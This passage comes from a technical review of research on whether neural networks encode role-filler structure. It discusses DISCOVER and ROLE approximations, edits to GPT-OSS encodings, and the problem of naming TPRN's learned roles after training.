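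The schemes also nearly tied on ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues fitted five schemes to InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The errors, as a fraction of the error on random vectors, ranged only from 0.16 for tree roles to 0.19 for bag-of-words. A test using analogies did separate some of the schemes. If roles run from left to right, the encoding of "I see now" minus that of "I see" should equal the encoding of "you know now" minus that of "you know", because both differences leave only "now" in third place. If roles run from right to left, the two differences need not be equal. Across a set of such analogies, InferSent's encodings agreed best with bidirectional roles and worst with bag-of-words.

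### Subject or second word

In one of the language-model experiments, a perfect fit does not settle what a role means. McCoy and colleagues gave seven models sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" and took each model's vector for the full stop, assuming that it summarises the sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave it DISCOVER's approximations instead. When the approximations used the roles subject, verb and object, the network reconstructed every sentence.

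In these sentences the subject is always the second word from the left and the fourth from the right. McCoy and colleagues point out that bidirectional roles would capture effectively the same information, so they did not test them here. The result is good evidence that the models keep the two nouns in separate roles, but it is no evidence that one of those roles is "subject".

To separate the two readings, McCoy and colleagues used sentences with varied structure, including passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses. The syntactic scheme gives each word a role based on its path through the sentence's grammatical tree. Bidirectional roles fitted substantially better than these syntactic roles. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that the reconstruction task favoured word order. They therefore trained new networks to produce a parse of the sentence from the full stop's vector,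 but bidirectional roles still fitted better.

High substitution accuracy does not show that an approximation contains everything in the original vector. On the same sentences, the reconstruction network for the middle layer of the language model GPT-OSS was right 71% of the time with the model's real vectors and 96% with the bidirectional approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain the same structure in a noisier form. That seems plausible, but DISCOVER may also have removed information that the reconstruction network did not need.

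Syntactic roles did better when GPT-OSS had to use the approximations. McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors with approximations for nearly all of the input while it did six tasks, three of which involved rewriting sentences, for example in the passive. Roles designed for the specific task fitted best in all six. For the rewriting tasks, these were syntactic positions, such as "adjective modifying the object". However, linear roles came close, and the task-specific scheme had the most roles in five of the six tasks. So a model may use linear roles in one place and grammatical ones in another, and a role's label should specify which vectors and which task it describes.

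### Limits of a good fit

A richer role scheme can always reproduce a simpler one. If bidirectional roles with the same position from the left, such as "second and third from last" and "second and fourth from last", always share a vector, the scheme reduces to left-to-right. Bidirectional roles can therefore fit a network that uses only one direction. McCoy and colleagues note that finding the roles a network uses would require removing distinctions from a successful scheme until the fit got worse. They did not do this in 2026, because they wanted to know only whether any TPR fits.

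DISCOVER can also succeed without separating roles from fillers. If there are at least as many role dimensions as roles, and at least as many filler dimensions as fillers, each role and each filler can have its own vector with a single 1. The outer product for each pair then has a single 1 in a different position, so W can store an unrelated vector for every pair, which makes the fit a lookup table in the form of a TPR. The fits to lists of nouns met this condition, with 300 filler dimensions for 300 nouns and 100 role dimensions for 12 roles.

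To discourage lookup tables, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty on the number of dimensions in use and tested role-filler pairs that DISCOVER had not seen. For examples from three language models with five such pairs each, substitution accuracy was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, although the fits without the penalty had worked well on familiar pairs. Two descriptions can evidently agree on all the data used to fit them and still differ in what they imply about the network.

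A good fit also doesn't show which binding operation a network uses. McCoy and colleagues explain that the other major binding methods, including the holographic reduced representations mentioned earlier, are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map, so DISCOVER would succeed with any of them. Explicit-binding networks avoid this particular uncertainty because their designers chose the operation.

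The right scheme may also not be among those tested. None of the six schemes fit well for one of the 2018 networks, which read and wrote digits in both directions at once. Palangi and colleagues did not compare rival schemes for TPRN. They could have checked whether position in the question, or just the previous word, explains TPRN's selections as well as grammar does.

### Learning factors without labels

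DISCOVER compares descriptions of an existing network. Whether training will find the intended roles is a separate problem, and there is a well-known negative result about it from research on images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered data generated by several independent factors, such as an object's position and colour. They proved that no method can recover the factors from the data alone without assumptions about both the model and the data.

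A simple case shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random numbers, each from the standard bell curve, and define

```
u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2        u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
```

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any set of images generated from z₁ and z₂ could equally have come from u₁ and u₂, with an extra step that converts them back to z₁ and z₂. But each u depends on both z's, so a representation that separates one pair mixes the other. A learner trained only on images cannot determine which pair generated them. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited data would not help.

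Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, and found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method. They could not pick out the well-separated models without labels.

The theorem concerns independent factors learned without supervision, so it does not apply directly to a network like TPRN. A word's meaning and its grammatical function are related, and TPRN learns from correct answers as well as text. But those answers don't specify which part of an encoding should carry grammar. Using an outer product of two dictionaries is an assumption about the model, and it helps only if language divides in the same way. Locatello and colleagues say that learning separate factors may be possible in practice, given suitable assumptions. Soft TPR's success does not contradict the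 theorem, because its training included supervision.

### Counting explanations

Other kinds of explanation of networks can also be non-unique. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions and counted every explanation that met the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

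The experimenters first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each as a combination of logic gates. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the neurons' values were changed. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places between them.

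As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions. The difference between sorting and reversal is similar, since fewer descriptions fit a network that has to do more with its vectors.

These counts probably overstate the problem for roles. A circuit passes if it works alone, so two circuits that pass may both be active parts of one redundant computation. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which requires showing that the parts left out of an explanation have no effect. DISCOVER's schemes also have to fit whole vectors with the same few roles across thousands of inputs, which rules out far more than a true-or-false answer does. But in both DISCOVER and the algorithm-first search, the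 analyst proposes a structure and then looks for it, so finding it does not show that a search for a different structure would have failed.

There is no agreed way to choose among explanations that pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined. Even so, two different explanations could both be faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes that good explanations compress what they describe. For the network that reverses digits, this criterion would favour six right-to-left roles, with an accuracy of 0.99, over 21 bidirectional roles, with an accuracy of 1.00. It would not decide between "subject, verb, object" and "second, third and fifth word", because each uses three roles.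 Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity could not single out one explanation. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (November 2025) still listed the uniqueness of explanations among the field's open problems.

### When several descriptions will do

A role description may not need to be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues give the pragmatic reply that an explanation may only need to predict what a network does or help someone control it. Several explanations can do that. They give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

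This reply works well for changes that the next layer can undo, because two dictionaries that differ only in numbering or scale describe the same network, and choosing between them has no practical effect. It also works for "subject" and "second word" as long as every sentence has the form "The spy helped the poet". But unlike the two versions of mechanics, these two labels lead to different predictions about other sentences. In "Yesterday the spy helped the poet", the second word is "the", so a tool that looked there for the subject would find an article instead of "spy".

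## Whether the network uses a role as its label says

A role's label also implies that the network uses the role as labeled. If role 6 means "subject", then moving a word out of role 6 should make the network behave as if that word were no longer the subject. A match between the role and a grammatical category cannot confirm this, because a network might compute a role and then not use it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

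Suppose a layer encodes each word as two numbers, and the second is 0.9 for determiners and −0.9 for all other words. A probe could pick out the determiners perfectly. But if the next layer gives the second number a weight of zero, the network does not use it, and changing it has no effect on the output.

The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar distinction using a sculpture. The sculpture represents something when it stands in a gallery, but not when someone uses it as a paperweight. The paper's test for use is to change an internal state and see whether the relevant behaviour changes. Its example is OthelloGPT, where a probe can reconstruct the board from the network's internal state. To test whether the network uses that information, experimenters added a vector that switches one square from "yours" to "mine" and compared the network's predicted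 moves before and after.

Soulos and colleagues note that some networks fail at a task even though their encodings contain the information needed for it. This may be true of Russin and colleagues' ordinary transformer, which tracked products well but often got the answer wrong. The precision figures for TPRN and the clusters in TPGN and the TP-Transformer are also evidence only that the information is present, not that the networks use it.

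### Constituent surgery on a three-letter list

Constituent surgery tests whether a network uses a role as its label says by replacing one role-filler pair inside an encoding. Suppose a network reverses lists, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q, and uses left-to-right roles. To make it behave as if the third letter had been U, an analyst would replace the pair that binds Z to the third role with one that binds U to that role.

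1. Use DISCOVER to fit letter vectors, role vectors and the matrix W to the network's encodings.
2. Give the network Q M Z and record its encoding.
3. Subtract W(Z ⊗ r₃), the fitted contribution of Z in third place.
4. Add W(U ⊗ r₃), the fitted contribution of U in third place.
5. Pass the result to the network's decoder, which should now write U M Q.

With perpendicular roles and no W, each letter is a column of the table. Let Q = (1, 2), M = (3, 1), Z = (0, 2) and U = (2, 0).

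```
| 1 3 0 |   | 0 0 0 |   | 0 0 2 |   | 1 3 2 |
| 2 1 2 | − | 0 0 2 | + | 0 0 0 | = | 2 1 0 |
```

In a trained network, W spreads every pair over the whole encoding, so the edit changes every number in it a little. Changing a role works the same way. To exchange Q and Z, the analyst subtracts Q-in-first and Z-in-third and adds Z-in-first and Q-in-third.

Surgery is a stricter test than substitution accuracy, though by less than it may seem. The edited encoding equals the approximation for Q M U plus a leftover, which is whatever the approximation for Q M Z failed to capture:

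```
edited encoding = TPR(Q M U) + [encoding(Q M Z) − TPR(Q M Z)]
```

High substitution accuracy already shows that the decoder can read the part of the encoding that DISCOVER captures. Surgery also tests the part DISCOVER misses, because that part stays in the edited encoding. If the network kept a second copy of Z there, the edit would not remove it, and the decoder might still write Z.

McCoy and colleagues used bidirectional roles to make 1,000 such edits in networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, and accuracy was nearly perfect. They left out standard transformers because each vector in those networks seemed to hold only one letter, so an edit would have replaced the whole vector instead of part of it.

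How the analyst finds the edit also matters. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call a learned edit's effect inflated if it exceeds the effect of replacing the network's whole state at the same place. The whole state includes everything the edited part contains, so a larger effect from the part alone suggests that the edit has done something other than swap in the intended information. They distinguish training objectives that reward a large effect, objectives that aim at a particular effect, and objectives that ignore the effect. DISCOVER seems to belong to the last group, because it learns only to imitate encodings. This makes inflation less likely than with methods that learn whichever edit changes the output.

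### "Time Lord"

The evidence about use in TPRN comes from its mistakes rather than from edits. Palangi and colleagues describe a test question that asks what type or genre of television show *Doctor Who* is. The network answered "Time Lord", which would suit a question about who someone is. It had also assigned the "Who" in the title to symbol 52, the filler it selects for "who" as a main question word, instead of symbol 98, which it
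 selects for names.

They report 4 errors of this type out of 9 (44%) when the network mislabels "Who", compared with 9% when it correctly selects symbol 98. They believe this is the first sign that one can trace a deep network's wrong outputs to specific errors in its internal representation, although they say such analysis is in its infancy.

In the sentence with the 44% figure, "25" is probably a slip for "52". Palangi and colleagues interpret symbol 25 as the "who" in "the actor who", and their table lists no "Who" from a name under that symbol. It lists 27 under symbol 52, 16 under symbol 97 and 126 under symbol 98. The "Time Lord" example also involves symbol 52.

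The 9 is harder to interpret because Palangi and colleagues call it the total number of errors, not the number of mislabelled names. The 44% would then be the share of wrong answers that were of the wrong type, and it would not show that mislabelling makes a wrong answer more likely. If the 9 errors came from the 27 names with symbol 52, the network was wrong in 33% of these cases. This is close to its overall rate of about 35%, the share of questions on which this version of TPRN fails to match a human answer exactly. Errors of the "Time Lord" type would make up 4 of the 27 cases, or 15%. The paper does not make clear what the 9% is a share of, so it is unclear whether to compare it with 15% or with 44%.

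Even if the 9 are all the relevant cases, the sample is tiny. A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 9 runs from about 14% to 79%, and every case involves the same television series. About half of the 27 mislabelled names also have role 1, the role for question phrases, compared with only one of the 126 correctly labelled names. Role 1 carries over from an earlier question word, so the wording of these questions may make them hard for the network, and the wrong symbol may be a by-product. Symbol 52 is a filler, so even a clear result would not have shown that the network uses its roles.

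### The missing experiment

A brief literature search found no later experiment that overwrites the role selections in a trained explicit-binding network, though one may exist. This is surprising because such networks should be the easiest to edit. In TPRN, for example, an analyst can set the role weights directly, without first fitting an approximation.

One could start with the "Time Lord" question by replacing the filler weights for "Who" with those typical of symbol 98, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes to a genre. Repeating this for all 27 names would show whether the wrong symbol causes the wrong answers.

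One could test a role's label with a passage such as "Jay saw Kay. Kim saw Jay." The answer to "Who did Jay see?" is Kay, and to "Who saw Jay?" it is Kim. If role 6 means "subject", then lowering Jay's weight on it in the first question, and raising Jay's weight on a role used for grammatical objects, should push the answer from Kay towards Kim. The experiment would also need a control edit of the same size that moves Jay to a role unrelated to subjects and objects, because otherwise a changed answer might show only that the edit had damaged the encoding.

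If the answer did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the word "did" also indicates that Jay is the subject, and the half of the network that reads from right to left encodes "Jay" separately, with roles that nobody has interpreted. The experimenter would also have to decide whether to recompute the encodings of the words after "Jay", since each word's encoding affects the next word's weights.

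A cruder first test would give every word the same average role vector and measure how far accuracy falls. If it barely falls, the network does not need its roles for this task, so their labels hardly matter.

### Learned roles in SCAN

In the stronger tests, researchers fitted roles to ordinary networks after training. Soulos and colleagues trained a recurrent network on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. The network encoded each command as a single vector of 100 numbers and translated 98.47% of the test commands entirely correctly.

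They then let ROLE learn up to 50 roles and compared the result with six schemes designed by hand.

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, blended | 94.83% |
| Learned, then retrained with one role per word | 92.44% |
| Learned, strongest role only | 81.71% |
| Neighbouring words | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.52% |
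| Tree position | 4.31% |

An analyst who tried only the hand-made schemes would have concluded that the network had no role-filler structure. ROLE found a scheme that works, but its roles had no names. Soulos and colleagues studied these roles on the training commands and wrote a 47-rule algorithm to predict them. The algorithm gives every word the right role in 98.7% of training commands and does equally well on test commands, which come from the same small grammar.

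Some of the rules are easy to understand. Role 30 occurs only with the word "and", and role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after", where the network must reverse the order of the two parts. A decoder could therefore use these two roles to work out a command's overall structure. In commands with "after", role 8 marks the last word of the first part and role 46 the last word of the second. The last word is useful to check because "twice" and "thrice" always come at the end of a part.

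But role 46 also goes to the action word in a simple command without "twice" or "thrice", and to the first word of one part of a command with "and". Even role 17 doesn't always mark "after" itself. In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", it goes to "opposite", and "after" gets role 43. No short label would cover such cases. Soulos and colleagues say each rule is readable but the scheme as a whole is not intuitively clear. They suggest its complexity may help explain why networks of this kind generalise poorly to unfamiliar types of command.

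They also argue that 47 rules is a small number. The commands contain 151,688 words, so a scheme with no regularities could have needed that many rules. By their crude estimate, describing what each of the encoding's 100 numbers responds to would take at least 200 lines. The first comparison is convincing, but the second assumes two lines per number, and nobody has shown that an accurate description of that length exists.

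The surgery used these handwritten rules to choose the roles, so it tested the analysts' interpretation as well as ROLE's fit. In the command above, replacing "run" with "look" in role 11 changed the last part of the output from running to looking. Soulos and colleagues then made four more edits to the same encoding, replacing "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The output was correct after each edit. They report high accuracy across such series of edits.

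These edits replaced words with others of the same category. Soulos and colleagues also updated the roles of other words where the rules required it, but they never replaced "and" or "after", which would have changed many roles at once. The results therefore show that the decoder reads the fillers in their assigned roles. They provide less evidence about the effect of changing the structure.

### Four sentence encoders

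The results were different for four networks that encode English sentences. Soulos and colleagues fitted ROLE to each and compared ROLE's error with that of bag-of-words roles.

| Encoder | Error with learned roles | Error with bag-of-words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.000405 | 0.000434 | −7% |
| Skip-thought | 0.0000930 | 0.0000887 | +5% |
| SST | 0.00558 | 0.00938 | −41% |
| SPINN | 0.139 | 0.176 | −21% |

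They conclude that the results provide no evidence of compositional structure in these encodings, though they call the results "not definitive". This is fair for InferSent and Skip-thought, but perhaps too pessimistic for SST, a network for judging sentiment, where the learned roles reduced the error by two fifths. The comparison also measures only how closely ROLE approximates the vectors. It doesn't involve editing an encoding and running a decoder on the result, so it cannot show which parts of an encoding the networks use.

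The tasks may explain much of the difference. SCAN follows strict rules, whereas a network can do very well at judging whether one sentence follows from another without using word order. Training is unlikely to make a network encode structure that its task doesn't require.

### Editing GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues ran the largest set of edits on GPT-OSS, the language model for which task-specific roles fitted best. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, running short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. When the approximations replaced the model's own vectors, its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task. This shows that the approximations contain the information the model needs for these tasks, but not that the model treats each role-filler pair as a separate part.

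The edits take more work than those in the list example because, under the best-fitting scheme, each word's vector contains a pair for that word and one for every word before it. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet." requires editing the vectors for "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop in every layer.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the predicted output 90.3% of the time on average.

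| Edit | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | Filler | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a program's list | Filler | 99% |
| Call a different function | Filler | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | Roles | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Role | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Roles | 95.8% |
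| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Roles | 89.2% |

Most of these are above the overall average, so some of the other types must be well below it.

The model's task was to put past-tense sentences into the present tense. A relative clause such as "who helped the doctor" is the same after "the editor" and "the editors" in the past tense, but in the present its verb must be "helps" after the singular and "help" after the plural. When an edit moved the clause from a singular object to a plural subject, the model usually changed the verb to the plural form. It was treating the clause as part of the subject, not just copying the words to a new place.

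McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits but changed only the edited word's own vectors, not its traces in later words' vectors. Filler edits worked almost as well, but success on role edits "dropped substantially", though not to zero. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word and to spread information about its position in the structure over the words that follow. A tool that looked for a word's role only in the word's own vector could therefore find a correct label and still miss much of the role information the model uses.

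### Sentence structure or word order

Linear roles had fitted the rewriting tasks almost as well as grammatical ones, so the edits might work by changing word order alone. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in grammar. In one pair, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place in both sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
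- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In the first sentence, the edit moves the adjective from a phrase attached to the subject onto the object. In the second, it moves the adjective from the object into a phrase attached to the object. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence.

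They tested eight such pairs. Edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. In 12 of the 16 mismatched combinations, they succeeded 7% of the time or less, which is strong evidence that the model uses grammatical position. The other four all involved relative clauses, and the mismatched edits worked 38% to 61% of the time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits are sensitive to structure, and the matched edit did work better in every case. But for relative clauses, a label such as "adjective modifying the object" describes only part of what the edit changes, because an edit designed for one grammatical position should not work more than half the time in another.

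### Leaving out combinations

Edits could also succeed in a network that stored each filler-role pair in a lookup table and had no separate roles for a label to describe. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues tested DISCOVER on pairs left out of its training, such as C in third place.

The baseline is demanding because it allows that an approximation with no systematic roles might still identify which letters are left over and which places are empty. If a list contains three unfamiliar pairs, such an approximation could arrange the three letters correctly by chance one time in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. For n unfamiliar pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

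DISCOVER was tested on two artificial networks that copy lists. One network's encoder was a TPR with random, untrained vectors, and the other's had a separate random vector for every filler-role pair. DISCOVER approximated both well on familiar pairs, but only its approximation of the TPR network worked on new ones. The TPR network is, loosely speaking, an explicit-binding network, but its roles had their meaning from the start, so the test doesn't show whether learned roles are interpretable.

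For GPT-OSS, the validation scores with two unfamiliar pairs were 94% for syllogisms and about 100% for programs and all three rewriting tasks, but only 43% for arithmetic, against a baseline of 50%. These scores are slightly inflated because McCoy and colleagues also used them to choose the strength of a penalty in DISCOVER's training, but the final tests showed the same gap between arithmetic and the other tasks.

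Edits to the numbers in arithmetic had worked 97.8% of the time, which shows that an edit can have the predicted effect even when there is no evidence that the role works independently of its filler. But the failure may be due more to DISCOVER than to GPT-OSS. There are only ten digits, and the experiment left each digit from 1 to 9 out of one of the three positions, so DISCOVER had few examples from which to learn a general pattern.

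McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from DISCOVER, so success on the other tasks doesn't show that GPT-OSS would handle combinations missing from its own training. They cite experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. A network might form a well-structured encoding only for combinations it has seen. In that case the role would be real and the network would use it, but the role still wouldn't be a true variable.

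### What the remaining errors mean

About one edit in ten did not have the predicted effect on GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 view that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. Limitivism lies between eliminativism, the view that symbols are at best a rough description of what networks do, and implementationalism, the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one.

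On this view, a role's label is approximately true of the network, and the errors show where the network departs from it. These departures might be noise, like the noise that McCoy and colleagues think they removed from the vectors for full stops, or they might be useful. Much of language depends on loose statistical regularities, and a network that departs from strict symbols may handle these better. If so, an analyst who reads only the roles would miss part of why the network does its task well.

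The errors may not all come from the network. DISCOVER may have fitted the right roles imprecisely, or fitted roles that merely resemble the right ones. Some errors may have nothing to do with roles, since GPT-OSS gets only 76% of the unedited syllogisms right. The tasks also favour a symbolic account. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could perform all of them perfectly, so any network that does them well must behave much like one on these inputs.

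The sceptic's more serious complaint is that "approximately symbolic" is hard to refute. A success rate of 90% fits it, but so would 80% or 97%, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit comes from training, network size, numerical precision or something else. The claim would be easier to test if it specified one of these. If the limit comes from size, for example, the same edits should fail less often in larger models of the same family.

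The pattern of failures could also help decide between the two sides. Failed edits should be scattered over all kinds of sentences if the deviations are noise, but should cluster if the role scheme leaves out something the model uses. The mismatched edits that worked too well did cluster, with all four cases involving relative clauses. This favours the sceptic on this point, because it suggests that the grammatical roles miss a regularity there.

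The successful edits are still difficult to explain without roles of some kind, because a description that had little to do with how the model works would not let an analyst move a clause and get the right verb ending. For GPT-OSS, then, the labels are good enough to predict the results of most edits on simple, regular tasks. Nobody seems to have run this test on TPRN, whose roles are part of its architecture.

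## Names given after training

McCoy and colleagues chose the role scheme for GPT-OSS themselves, so they knew what each role should mean before they tested it. Palangi and colleagues could name TPRN's roles only after they had trained the network. A critic can therefore call their interpretations post hoc:

- The roles have no meaning before training.
- People name them by looking at the words that select them.
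- People who look at examples tend to see patterns they already know.
- The name therefore comes from the analyst, and the architecture did not supply it.

Nobody disputes that the roles start without meaning, since Palangi and colleagues say so themselves. The other steps are less secure.

### A prediction made in advance

Palangi and colleagues write that, before looking at the results, they predicted that the roles would encode grammar and the fillers would encode word meanings. They gave subjects, objects and question phrases as examples of grammatical roles. Two of the six roles they later interpreted, role 6 and role 1, fit these examples. If the prediction did come first, these two names were not simply made up to fit the results.

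But the prediction was not very risky. Palangi and colleagues did not specify how many roles would be grammatical or how close a match had to be, so a wide range of results could support it. They accepted matches to a part of speech, a grammatical feature, a phrase type and a grammatical function. They also counted role 17 as a success, although they describe its category as semantic rather than syntactic, which is closer to what they had predicted for fillers. Some fillers correspond to function words or punctuation. Symbol 36 takes 71% of the occurrences of "a", 70% of "an" and 87% of "about", and symbol 30 takes 74% of question marks. Palangi and colleagues list both as further support for the hypothesis.

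### What inspection adds

Palangi and colleagues named each filler by reading its top words. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) discusses a similar practice with topic models, which group words by the documents they occur in. He classifies the practice as a post hoc technique that has drawn criticism.

Palangi and colleagues call symbol 55 "finance / property", but "place" would have been at least as good a name. They list all 22 of the symbol's words. Six are clearly about money or property ("price", "prices", "value", "rate", "income" and "property"). Seven refer to places ("city", "town", "village", "borough", "district", "country" and "nation"), and "capital" could be either.

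Researchers can't always name what a network has learned by inspecting it, however. Palangi and colleagues say that the meaning of symbol 97 for "who" is unclear. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a network built to find the parts of images. On photographs of house numbers, it found stroke-like shapes that people could not interpret, even though they expected digits. The survey also describes the opposite risk, that an evaluation based on existing labels will miss a useful concept the network has found because nobody has labelled it. A TPRN role that helps to answer questions but matches no grammatical category could look meaningless for this reason.

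Inspection is more reliable for roles than for ordinary neurons because the role weights are exposed. An analyst can list every word that selects role 9, or any of the other 19 roles, instead of judging the role from a few striking examples. A name such as "determiner" can then be checked against all of these words, and the precision and coverage figures could have shown it to be wrong. Palangi and colleagues used this approach for less than a third of the roles.

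The analyst supplies only the name "determiner", and the trained network settles which words select role 9, so naming the role after training undermines the interpretation less than it might seem to. A critic would need to make the stronger claim that this group of words matches the category by chance or would exist without any learning.

### Transparent parts with post hoc names

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which can be informative without revealing how the model works. A model can be transparent in three ways:

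- *Simulatability*: a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it reaches a unique solution.

TPRN is far too large for simulatability, and nobody has the proofs about its training that algorithmic transparency requires. The case for calling it transparent therefore rests on decomposability. The binding step has an intuitive explanation, because the network chooses a role and a filler and multiplies them. The parameters get one only when somebody names the roles. Lipton mentions this kind of overlap between transparency and post hoc explanation, in which people use post hoc analysis to find out what a model's parameters mean.

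Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticizes the practice of explaining a black box by building a second model to imitate it. The second model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect copy could replace the original. It can also match the black box's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

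TPRN computes with its role weights, so they are not a second model, unlike ROLE and DISCOVER, which imitate a network's encodings. But the statement "role 9 means determiner" is a very small second model, because it predicts which words select role 9. It is wrong for 4% of the words in the role and 30% of the articles in the text. It could also be right for the wrong reason, if role 9 responds to something that only tends to occur with determiners. Rudin would prefer to call such statements "trends" or "summaries", and "trend" seems fair here.

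Rudin defines an inherently interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrests with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, all of which had a meaning before training. TPRN constrains the model's form but not what its roles mean. *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the same distinction between neural networks whose concepts a researcher specifies and those that have to discover their own. Soft TPR and the argument positions in TP-N2F belong to the first group, and a learned role dictionary belongs to the second.

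The survey notes that even when people can read a network's concepts, the path from those concepts to the output often remains a black box. This is true of TPRN, which passes its bindings to several ordinary layers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures of post hoc methods to standard training, which does not create readable variables coupled to the prediction. TPRN's role weights, however, are coupled to the prediction, whether or not the names given to them are accurate.

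### How often luck would produce a match

A rough calculation illustrates how easily a good-looking match could arise. Its figures are invented, except for the number of roles and tags.

Hewitt and Liang use 45 part-of-speech tags. Comparing each of 20 roles with each tag takes 900 comparisons. If a meaningless role had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling any given category, an analyst would expect 0.9 false matches. Letting the analyst also join two tags under one name, as "predicate" joins verbs and adjectives, would add 990 categories. There would then be 20,700 comparisons and about 21 expected false matches, or about one per role.

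Whether one in a thousand is realistic depends on what is assumed to be random. If a role's 100 words were a random sample of running text, and a category made up 10% of that text, the chance that 80 or more of them belonged to the category would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. Random sampling of words therefore can't explain any of TPRN's roles.

Word frequency is a more serious threat, because one common word can supply most of a role's occurrences. Imagine a text in which ten common words, all from different categories, account for 3% of the text each. Thousands of rare words make up the other 70%. Each role picks every word in the vocabulary with a probability of 1%, regardless of meaning, and then takes all its occurrences. A role that picks exactly one common word has

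```
share of text from the common word  = 3.0%
share of text from rare words       = 1% of 70% = 0.7%
precision for the word's category   ≥ 3.0 / 3.7 = 81%
```

A role has about a 9% chance of picking exactly one of the ten. Among 20 meaningless roles, an average of 1.8 would do so, and the chance of at least one is 85%. Under these assumptions, frequency alone would usually produce a role about as precise as role 17, which has a precision of 82%.

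Role 17 probably did not arise this way. It covers only 4% of verbs, so it can't contain most occurrences of a very common verb such as "was". Role 9 looks more likely to have arisen this way because "the" dominates it, but it also contains many occurrences of "a", "an" and "its". A random role that contained "the" would also include these three only one time in a million.

The remaining explanation is that the grouping comes from the GloVe vectors rather than from luck or learning. The network computes role weights partly from these vectors, in which determiners probably lie close together. If so, even a formula with random weights might select "the", "a" and "its" together.

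### Controls

Five controls would address different parts of the charge.

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Scoring names on new data | Whether a name fits only the examples that suggested it |
| Blind raters | Whether people find grammar because they expect it |
| Random labels | How good a match the search finds when the categories mean nothing |
| Untrained network | Whether training produced the group of words |
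| Repeated training | Whether the role is an accident of one run |

One test could combine new data with blind raters. A reader who doesn't know the hypothesis would name TPRN's roles from half of the questions, with word lists from artificial roles mixed in. A second reader, who sees only the names, would then predict which words in the other half TPRN assigns to each role. The artificial roles are essential because words like "the" are common in both halves, so splitting the data does not control for word frequency.

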